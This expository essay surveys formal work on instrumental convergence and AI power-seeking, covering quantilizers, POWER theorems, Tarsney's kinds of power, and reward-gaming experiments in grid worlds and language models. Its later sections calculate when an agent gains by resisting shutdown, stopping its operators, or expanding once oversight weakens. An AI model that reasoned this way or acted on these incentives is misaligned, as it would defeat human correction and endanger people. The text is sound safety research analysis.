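| How the agent chooses | Chance of the robbery | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the trusted range | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
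| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000 |

The general rule holds because an action with probability p in the trusted range has a probability of at most p/q when the quantilizer chooses. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can be at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted range. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same cap achieves higher expected utility, because a quantilizer gives the best actions the full p/q that the cap allows.

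Unlike quantilization, a penalty on unusual actions does not guarantee a limit on how much more likely a harmful action becomes. *When to use quantilization* considers an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty for straying from the trusted range. That agent still tends to take the same action every time. If that action had a one-in-a-million chance in the trusted range, the agent has made it, and any harm it conceals, a million times more likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have made it at most a hundred times more likely.

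MIRI suggests that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources, or to hand its decisions to a maximiser, if such actions are bizarre by the standards of its trusted range. A range based on human behaviour would make bank robbery unlikely, since few people attempt it. But people often earn money and buy computers, so the quantilizer would still acquire resources on an ordinary scale. Choosing at random does little good by itself, because a range that gave every possible action equal weight would contain no information about what is normal or safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilizers with a uniform range of this kind, among other decision rules.

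The cap also weakens when the agent makes repeated decisions. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times more likely than it was in the trusted range. To avoid this, the agent could in principle choose whole plans instead of single steps, but someone would then have to supply a trusted range of plans.

The guarantee also assumes that the effects missing from the utility function are all harms. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden effects of imitating them average zero, but the top tenth might all be harmful, and the quantilizer would then lose 1,000 on average. *When to use quantilization* describes unlimited hidden effects in both directions as a fitting model for fully general, autonomous work. Under that model, only pure imitation keeps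 a guarantee. The paper treats whether any useful tasks meet Taylor's assumption as mainly a question for experiments. A reply on Forethought's newsletter adds that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer.

### What people ask for

Most of the jobs people give to machines are bounded, such as translating a contract, repairing a fault in a program or booking a flight, so this discussion might seem unnecessary. People want the machine to stop when the job is done, and a system that went on checking a translation for a week would be a bad product. The 32-paperclip agent also keeps checking because checks are assumed to be free, but in an office they usually cost money.

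That is a good reason to doubt that every assignment leads to unlimited acquisition, but it doesn't refute the argument, because people have open-ended aims too. Firms pursue profit, governments pursue growth, and researchers want to know more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) examines AI as a technology being developed inside a growth-based economy. In such an economy, somebody will want a machine that makes as much money as it can.

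A firm can split an open-ended aim into bounded tasks. A manager who wants more profit every year may ask an AI system only for a price list or a sales forecast. The manager keeps the open-ended aim, decides what to ask for next, and can notice when things go wrong. The firm loses that protection if it gives the manager's job to the AI system, with profit as its goal. Who chooses the next task therefore matters more than what share of tasks is bounded.

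### Bounded goals in trained systems

The ideal agents discussed so far pursue exactly the objective they have. A trained system may not, and two recent experiments suggest that bounding the reward doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent earned a reward for finishing. It also had three artificial "needs", for exploring, grasping and opening, and it gained reward when they fell and lost reward when they grew back. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses add up to the needs' combined starting level minus their combined final level. The starting level was 0.75, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

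Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the number of successful runs fell from 20 out of 20 to none. The agents that kept using the reset scored about 0.7, while the best routes to the goal scored at least 1.46 on the layouts that Metoyer sampled. An ideal maximiser would have reset its needs once or twice and still finished, but the trained agents behaved almost at random.

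Penalizing each use of the reset helped, but only when the penalty was large enough. The agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that they would still fail at 0.1, so finding the right penalty may take trial and error even in a toy world.

These agents failed by doing too little, unlike the runaway acquisition Bostrom feared. Runs without the reset action produced something closer to it. When the needs grew back quickly, up to 18 of 20 agents kept picking up and dropping the key, although this earned them far less than finishing the task would have. No run in the second task ended this way. These results come from one training method in two small grid worlds.

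In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a bounded objective in words. Each model had to keep a level close to 100 while random changes raised and lowered it. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add. It received one point per unit added, but lost ten points per unit of distance from the target whenever the level was more than ten units away. With one level to maintain, both models mostly succeeded across ten runs each.

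With two independent levels, some runs started well and then went badly wrong. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about forty steps, then pushed the second more than 200 units too high. In another, it added 30 units, then 35, and eventually 325 at a time, until one level was almost 11,000 above its target. By then it was gaining 325 points a step and losing about 110,000.

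Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that such failures resemble a runaway maximiser. They suggest several possible causes, including that the models maximise by default and that they tend to copy their own recent answers. The run that rose by five each time looks more like copying, since the extra units were useless to the model and lowered its score. Whatever the cause, understanding a limit for forty steps didn't ensure that a model would respect it for a hundred. Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated failures by hand, don't report how often they occurred, and tested two small models from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the rate in current systems.

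Some bounded goals may arise in training without anyone intending them, and developers could make use of them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI system's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. Its central case is a system that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because it also wants to score well. If developers gave it the high score anyway, it might concentrate on the work. The proposal applies only as long as nobody has caught the system behaving dangerously, and only if satisfying the preference doesn't make the system less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious goals. The preference must also be one that developers can satisfy. They can easily give a system full marks, but a system that wants as much computing power as possible will still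 want more however much they give it.

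## Freedom of action: options, power and what has been proved

Energy, money and computing power are useful because they let an agent do things it otherwise couldn't. Several researchers have studied this range of options directly, regardless of which resource provides it, to find out whether agents with very different goals would all prefer to have more options.

"Freedom of action" can mean breadth of options, which is how many different results an agent could bring about, or absence of interference from others. A castaway alone on an island has nobody to stop her, but she can do little. A bank manager can do far more, although a regulator can forbid some of it. The mathematical work mostly concerns breadth, and it takes an agent's options as given, regardless of what limits them.

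### Empowerment

Empowerment measures the breadth of an agent's options without reference to any goal. It captures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later senses, and is defined as the greatest amount of information that its observations n steps later could carry about the actions it took. If chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. Using base 2, an agent that can reach eight has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one that senses the same thing whatever it does has an empowerment of zero. Researchers have used empowerment in place of a goal, and an agent that only tries to keep it high can balance a pole without being instructed to.

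Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment depends on n, the number of steps one looks ahead, and that no value of n is the right one. Empowerment can also miss combinations. Suppose one restaurant serves either soup followed by fish or salad followed by pie, while another lets diners combine either starter with either main course. Both offer two dishes at each course, so a diner's empowerment is 1 bit at every step in both. But only the second restaurant serves soup followed by pie, so a diner who wants that meal has more control there.

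### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues wanted a measure that takes goals into account. They model an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between states, sometimes randomly. At each step, the agent receives the reward that its reward function assigns to its current state. It discounts exponentially, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

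A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other earns a higher expected total. Write V(s) for the total that an optimal policy earns from state s. This depends on the reward function R, so it measures how well placed the agent is to achieve one particular goal. Turner and colleagues follow a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and so they average over many reward functions:

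POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the totals from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that shuts down stays in the shutdown state for ever. With γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is ten times that state's reward. Subtracting the present reward leaves nine times that reward, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 leaves the reward itself, so the agent's power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

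Reaching a state is worth less if the agent can't stay there. In one room that Turner and colleagues describe, the agent can remain in one of two places but must leave the other after a single step. A very patient agent's power there is about 7/12, lower than 2/3, because it has to keep alternating between the two places whenever the place it must leave is the better one.

### What "most reward functions" means

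These averages depend on which goals are included. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid favouring one set of goals, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They call an action better for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative, so a tie counts as "most".

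In a simple example, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and can't leave the one it chooses. It is so patient that only its final state matters. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the agent shuts itself down in those six cases and goes elsewhere in the other eighteen.

Shutdown is also best a quarter of the time if the rewards are independent and identically distributed and ties have probability zero, because each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. With 99 other end states, shutdown would be best one time in a hundred.

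The general proof swaps rewards between end states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another end state produces a function that favours that other state. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it. In the small case there are three possible swaps, so the ratio is three to one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends this reasoning beyond optimal policies to agents that choose in many other ways. These agents only have to be retargetable, which means roughly that suitable changes to their goals would switch their choice from one set of options to the other.

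The counting applies equally to the other end states, since each is also best only a quarter of the time. Likewise, a robot would tend not to idle forever in one particular spot in a room. It might well pass through that spot on its way somewhere else, but it can't do the same with shutdown because it can't come out again. Turner and colleagues conclude that a patient optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown entirely. In a Pac-Man position where a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, such an agent tends to go another way, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

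The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds for any degree of patience, but it requires a closer match between the options, in which the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after the other, with only the states relabelled. For an agent that cares only about the next step, extra options later make no difference, and "most" may amount to a tie between the two actions.

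Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because it can do less with a broken vase than with a whole one.

### When seeking power is a mistake

An optimal agent does not always seek power. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small map, and the following case gives the same numbers. An agent can go straight to a junction that leads to two end states, or it can go to a waiting room, where it can stay for ever or continue to the same junction. The waiting room gives it three places to end up, so its power there is 3/4, compared with 2/3 at the junction. But the visit wastes a step unless the waiting room has the highest reward of the three, so a patient agent should go there only in that case, which happens one time in three.

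The formula also counts options that the agent would never find. Some choice of numbers will win next week's lottery, but we would not say that an ordinary player has the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant based on the best policy the agent knows. By this measure, an agent can gain power by learning, without acquiring anything else. In an environment with five end states, with rewards again spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

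### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet formally understand whether or when policies that seek power would disempower anyone else. Their theorems give some reason to expect that the chess robot would resist being unplugged, but they don't show that it would rob a bank.

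They also assume that the agent always knows what state it is in and acts optimally, which is rarely true outside small problems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do include resources in their model, but the model describes a universe they constructed for the purpose.

### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether counting states can predict anything. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent there can move freely between dreams but can never leave, and it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If nine dreams replaced the shutdown state in the earlier case, Dreamland would contain nine of the twelve end states and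 would be best three quarters of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with an awkward choice. If they accept the result, designers could remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dreams as nearly the same, they can no longer draw a conclusion about shutdown just by counting states.

The reply about sophisticated agents is surely right, and it weakens the counting argument. The number of states matters only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. For a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, it matters whether it has a steel mill, but not which sheep it counts. It avoids both shutdown and Dreamland because neither produces paperclips, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the number of states.

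Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though swapping two of those numbers would have produced an agent that stayed on. Thorstad compares it to a man who could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values only the first. Helping her is best in a quarter of the rearrangements of his values, the same share as for shutdown in the four-state case. But that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out honest, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others.

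Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement equal weight in the count, but they acknowledge that some are more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turning their fractions into probabilities requires knowing how training selects an agent's goals.

### Goals that fit the training

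Krakovna and Kramar, two DeepMind researchers, had already taken a step in that direction. Their 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counts only the goals compatible with an agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour during training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit this training perfectly. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

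Suppose the trained agent meets a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training does not constrain the rewards of states it never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal consistent with its training. They start with a goal that favours shutdown and swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other state's reward repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to carry on.

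If n states allow such an exchange, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is three quarters if n is 3, and 99% if n is 99.

A state counts towards n only if the agent's expected visits to it, after discounting, add up to more than one. Suppose an agent first reaches a state on its tenth step and then stays there. Its discounted visits add up to:

γ⁹/(1 − γ)

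This is about 3.9 when γ = 0.9, so the state qualifies. It is about 0.004 when γ = 0.5, so a less patient agent could reasonably prefer shutdown. More states qualify as γ approaches 1.

This only partly answers Thorstad's objection. The goals now have some connection to training, but Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any of them. Real training might strongly favour some compatible goals over others, in which case the objection applies again.

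Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also assumes that no state from training is reachable from the new situation and that the shutdown state is itself unfamiliar, so it doesn't cover a system whose developers trained it to accept shutdown. Rewards also can't be negative, since an agent that expected only bad results from carrying on would have a reason to stop early. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these conditions as simplifications and call for research into how likely they are to hold.

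### Random desires and resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants that an advanced machine's desires might be random, but argues that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. He represents desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world could be, draws the numbers at random, and asks which actions become more likely than chance. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, neither does, because every set of desires that favours one action (robbing a bank, for example) is matched by an equally likely set that favours the other (leaving it alone).

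Gallow does find three biases, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance. A certain outcome might be worth a great deal or very little, while a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, which tends to be closer to the middle. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose a machine chooses between one certain outcome and two separate coin-flips, each between two further outcomes. If the values follow a normal distribution, it chooses the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin-flip about 32%, so the bias is small.

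The other two biases are towards preserving the machine's present desires and towards actions that give it more choices later. If one action leads to a fixed outcome and another lets the machine choose later between two different outcomes, it takes the second action two times in three. This agrees with Turner and colleagues.

But Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. More resources and more choices often go together, but they can conflict. A machine might obtain a large budget by signing a contract that ties it to one project for ten years. Thorstad cites Gallow's further point that disempowering humans could reduce the machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

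Gallow's results are a good reason not to infer resource-seeking merely from ignorance of what an agent wants. They are less of a problem for the claim that open-ended objectives favour acquiring resources. If every possible world is assigned a random value, a world with a thousand paperclips is no more likely to have a high value than one with ten, so hardly any of these random desires would amount to wanting more of something. Some of the goals people give machines are open-ended, so resources may be more useful to real systems than to agents with random desires.

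### Tarsney's four kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the idea that agents pursue power. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards at each step. His agents make a finite series of choices, with chance events along the way, and care only about the final outcome. At each point, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

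Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities come from a random process. The process must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He asks whether such an agent would choose a more powerful position over a less powerful one, for four meanings of "more powerful".

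| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Does a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to move in all directions from each | Almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the weaker position's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely as not |
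| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to move in all directions from each lottery | More likely than not |

Suppose three outcomes, A, B and C, each have a probability of 1/3, and the agent can't change this. If it gained the option of raising A's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/4 each for B and C, it would have more power in the sense of inclusion. The option helps an agent that prefers A to the average of B and C, and makes no difference to other agents. An agent with random preferences might therefore gain and can't lose, which is the idea behind Tarsney's first proposition.

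If the agent could raise the probability of any one of the three outcomes to 1/2, it would have more power in the sense of interiority. An agent that wants only A would improve its chances from 1/3 to 1/2, and one that wants only to avoid C would improve them from 2/3 to 3/4. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes gains something, and this holds in general by Tarsney's second proposition. Such an agent would also give something up for the extra power. The one that wants only A, for example, would accept up to a one-in-three risk of ending up with nothing.

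Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because extra options may help only agents that would have chosen the position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the same as the lottery for going up, with the first two outcomes swapped. The second moves more probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. Tarsney's third proposition therefore guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. Under permuted interiority, a random agent is more likely to choose the position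 with more power, although an agent may still choose the weaker position because it contains the outcome it wants.

### Do resources give an agent this kind of power?

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority, because they help with whatever it is trying to do. If so, his second proposition implies that practically every agent would find them attractive. But he concedes that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

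Another £20 improves the chance that the woman travelling to her sister's wedding will see the ceremony, but no amount of money changes the chance of rain that afternoon. If a wet wedding and a dry one count as different outcomes, there is a direction in which she can't change the probabilities, so interiority fails. Inclusion may still hold if she gives nothing up to get the money and can still take the bus. But even inclusion is rare in practice, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

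Tarsney thinks the propositions may still be useful approximations. Economists learn from models of games that go on forever, although no real game does. But such an approximation supports only a tendency to acquire resources when doing so takes little effort and rules out few other options.

His agents also neither like nor dislike the pursuit of power itself. An agent that strongly disliked seeking power might refuse even a position that gave it more of everything, so no kind of power would attract all agents. Tarsney suggests that someone who knew nothing about the agent should consider a liking for power as probable as a dislike, in which case agents might still tend to seek power. He leaves the question for later work.

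### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney's fifth proposition rules out a single measure of power that could rank every pair of positions and predict which of the two a random agent would choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

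An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to eliminate that outcome, because it then gets something it likes for certain instead of 11 times out of 12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both agents' choices. Predicting which position a random agent would probably choose requires knowing whether such agents are usually easy or hard to please.

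Real decisions often have this form. A company with money to spend might insure itself against disaster or bet on a new product, and both give it more control over its future. An observer who knew only that the company wanted power couldn't predict which it would choose.

### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please, because it could choose its favourite outcome. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would serve such an agent nearly as well, and so would be nearly as attractive.

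Whether the agent would try to gain near-absolute power depends on what it would give up. The better its prospects without the attempt, the more confident of success it would have to be, as with the AI system that people might pay not to rebel. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be most informative about machines with a good chance of near-absolute power and poor prospects without it. He thinks the results may be of little use for predicting what a machine would do in a world where many powerful parties limit one another, as they do today.

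An agent can have even absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but are deferential enough to accept any other topping one of them suggests. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting her choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. An agent that seeks power among people who disagree with it therefore has some reason to reduce theirs, but Tarsney hasn't proved when this happens or how far the agent would go.

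## Resources as a means to survival and other instrumental goals

An agent can use resources directly for its final goal, as a chess robot does when it buys computing power to improve its play. It can also use them to pursue the other four instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, which are survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning and better technology. It therefore has a reason to acquire things that seem unrelated to its final goal, such as a fireproof building for the chess robot, because the robot can't win games if it is destroyed in a fire.

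### Backups and defences

Omohundro expected systems to strengthen themselves physically, keep multiple copies of their data, check the data for errors, and store the copies in different places because damage is usually local. All of this takes materials, memory and space.

Suppose fire has a 10% chance of destroying any given site in a year. If an agent keeps copies of itself at two distant sites, and fires at the two sites are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A third such site would reduce it to 0.1%. Two copies in one building would burn together, so the second would add almost no protection against fire. Distance doesn't protect against software faults, though, because copies that run the same software share them.

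Bostrom argues that if software can copy itself, the survival of a particular machine may not matter much as long as something with the same goals carries on. Omohundro thought each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This reason seems weak for exact copies but stronger when the agent relies on helpers it has built or hired.

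To see how much defence can be worth, take an agent that uses all its resources to make 1 unit a year of whatever it values, and that faces a 10% chance of destruction at the end of each year. It is certain to make the first unit, has a 90% chance of surviving to make another, and an 81% chance of making one after that. Its expected total is:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/0.1 = 10

In general, the expected total is the yearly output divided by the yearly risk. If the agent spends half its resources on defence, perhaps by running a backup site, and this cuts the risk to 1%, it makes only half a unit a year but expects far more in all:

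0.5/0.01 = 50

The agent places no value on its own survival in this calculation. It defends itself only because it makes nothing after its destruction.

More defence isn't always better. If the agent spent 95% of its resources on defence and cut the risk to 0.5%, it would expect 0.05/0.005, or 10 again. The benefits also take a long time to arrive. Over the next ten years, the agent expects about 6.5 units without defences and 4.8 with them. Defences raise its expected total only if it cares about at least the next 19 years, so an agent with a short deadline has much less reason to protect itself.

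Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about survival without assuming that the agent makes anything. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the probabilities of different outcomes. A surviving agent can get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too, so it has more power in his sense of inclusion. He admits that this is somewhat idealised. People may, for instance, treat an idle machine differently from a wrecked one.

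### Keeping the same goals

An agent can use spare memory and computing power to check that nobody has altered its goals and no fault has damaged them. Resources also make it easier for the agent to refuse offers to change its goals. A chess robot that can't pay for electricity will win no games. If an advertiser offers to pay its bills provided it also comes to value selling shoes, the offer is worth accepting by the robot's present goal, because it will win some games, though fewer than it would with a secure income. Omohundro gives a similar example, in which a marketer pays a very poor system to modify its goals to promote the marketer's products, an offer that a system with savings could refuse.

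Bostrom describes another way scarcity could change an agent's goals. Storing and processing a complicated utility function takes memory and computation. The agent therefore has a reason to delete any part that uses a lot of either and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. With plenty of memory, it has less reason to do so.

But the pursuit of resources can give an agent reason to change its goals. Trading partners may refuse to deal with an agent that would break its promises whenever that suited it. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal, and let others verify the change. It would gain access to profitable deals by giving up some of its freedom to pursue its original goal. Whether a wealthier agent will have more stable goals therefore depends on how it expects to get its wealth.

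### Better reasoning and better technology

More computing power lets an agent consider more plans, or the same plans sooner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing this in their model with an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns, but can act more often once it acquires certain resources. They consider this crude, partly because their model treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, so it can't easily represent the agent rebuilding its own mind.

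An agent will not always want to improve its reasoning. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and that thinking takes time and storage. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. However, Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, because its lead might let it decide how all the resources within reach are used. Such an agent could use computing power to reason better, then use its improved reasoning to acquire far more computing power.

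Similarly, research takes materials, energy and equipment, and better technology gets more out of all of them. Omohundro notes that an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its existence. The value of an improvement therefore depends on how long the agent expects to last. Suppose an improvement takes 3 units of resources and raises yearly output by 10%. The undefended agent would gain 0.1 units a year for an expected ten years, or 1 unit in all, so it should not make the improvement. The defended agent would gain only 0.05 units a year, but over an expected hundred years it would gain 5 units, more than the improvement takes.

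Better technology is generally useful to an agent, but some inventions can also make it less secure. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with no significant rivals might still leave some technology undeveloped. One reason is that it might not be certain of remaining stable. A world government, for example, might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses.

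### How resources and security reinforce each other

An agent has more reason to acquire resources when it is more likely to survive. If it has a 10% risk of not surviving each year, producing one more unit a year adds 10 units to its expected total. If the risk is 1%, the same increase adds 100. An agent also has more reason to protect itself when it has more resources. Cutting the yearly risk from 2% to 1% adds 50 units to the expected total of an agent that produces 1 unit a year, and 500 if it produces 10.

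Extra resources also make security easier to maintain. If the defences require the same resources however large the agent becomes, an agent that doubles its resources from 1 to 2 can keep using 0.5 for defence and use the other 1.5 to make things. Its expected total then triples, from 50 to 150. In practice, a larger agent would probably have more to guard.

Bostrom thought that this process might continue indefinitely as expansion became easier. In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build ever stronger defences around the planet, even if each new layer added very little safety.

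The loop is weaker if some of the risk remains whatever defences the agent builds. If the agent cannot reduce its risk below 1% a year, it has no reason to devote more resources to security once it reaches that level. It may still want resources for its final goal, but an agent with a bounded goal could stop acquiring them at that point.

### Freedom from interference

Besides fires and faults, an agent may face people who switch it off or take back the resources they have given it. Suppose the defended agent's operators might switch it off, which raises its total yearly risk from 1% to 5%. Its expected total falls from 50 to 0.5/0.05, or 10. If they instead took back half its resources, and it gave up its defences to keep working, it would expect a total of only 5. The agent would do better by its own goal if the operators could do neither, so it has a reason to prevent them.

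A machine whose utility function counts only chess games has this reason to avoid shutdown whatever its operators intend, even if they are right to switch it off. Turner and colleagues' theorem about patient agents avoiding shutdown concerns the same incentive. Omohundro adds that if the chess robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

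People can therefore be in danger from an agent even if they own nothing it could use. Bostrom counts humans as physical resources in a footnote, where he adds that they might also be threats. An agent with all the matter and energy it needs may have no further use for people as materials, but it still has a reason to care whether they can switch it off.

Other powerful machines could also interfere with the agent or use up what it wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a superintelligence would prefer to share the universe with as few others like it as possible, ideally none, because that would leave more resources for its open-ended preferences. If its preferences were easy to satisfy, it would object to a rival only because the rival might threaten it.

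The strength of the incentive depends on what else the agent would lose by ending the interference. Operators who can switch a machine off may also supply its electricity and replace its broken parts. If the machine in the example had a 20% chance of failing each year without them, it would expect only 2.5 units on its own, compared with 10 under their control, so it would do better to keep them. The incentive also disappears if the agent's goals give it nothing to lose by stopping. As Thorstad stresses, an agent may have other values that outweigh an instrumental gain.

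### When restraint pays

Trying to acquire more can itself make an agent less safe. Return to the defended agent, which expects 50 units when nobody is trying to stop it. If it doubles its resources and still spends half of them on defence, it can make 1 unit a year. At a risk of 1%, it would then expect 100. But suppose that people notice the growth, find it alarming and begin to oppose the agent, and that this raises the risk to 5%:

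1/0.05 = 20

The agent does better to keep the resources it has than to double them. Doubling is worthwhile only if the yearly risk stays below 2%. The agent can reach this conclusion without caring about the people who would oppose it.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI system might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such a system is less likely to win a conflict, so it has less motive to start one. In his view, the threat depends on how much the system expects to gain from cooperation compared with aggression.

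Suppose the agent in the example could try to end all opposition. If it succeeded, it could double its resources at a risk of 1%, so it would expect 100 units. If it failed, it would be destroyed immediately. With 50 units to lose, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If its operators were already likely to switch it off and it expected only 10 units without trying, a chance of just over 10% would be enough. Controls that leave an agent with little to lose can therefore weaken its reason for restraint, unless they also make success less likely. The same comparison matters for bargaining and deterrence between people and AI systems.

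### Why restraint may not last

An agent that holds back because of opposition has a reason to expand once the opposition no longer works, even if its goal and its attitude to people stay the same. Suppose the agent has improved its defences, or people have become less watchful, so that doubling its resources would now raise the risk only to 1.5%. It would expect 1/0.015, or about 67 units, if it expanded, compared with 50 if it didn't.

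Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that calculates the decimals of pi. People might be able to arrange things so that promoting human welfare is its best way to get more decimals, but he warns that if that changed, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He concludes that it is dangerous to rely on instrumental reasons to guarantee the good conduct of a machine that might become extremely powerful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise find that the agents in their model cooperate only while cooperation gains them more than force would.

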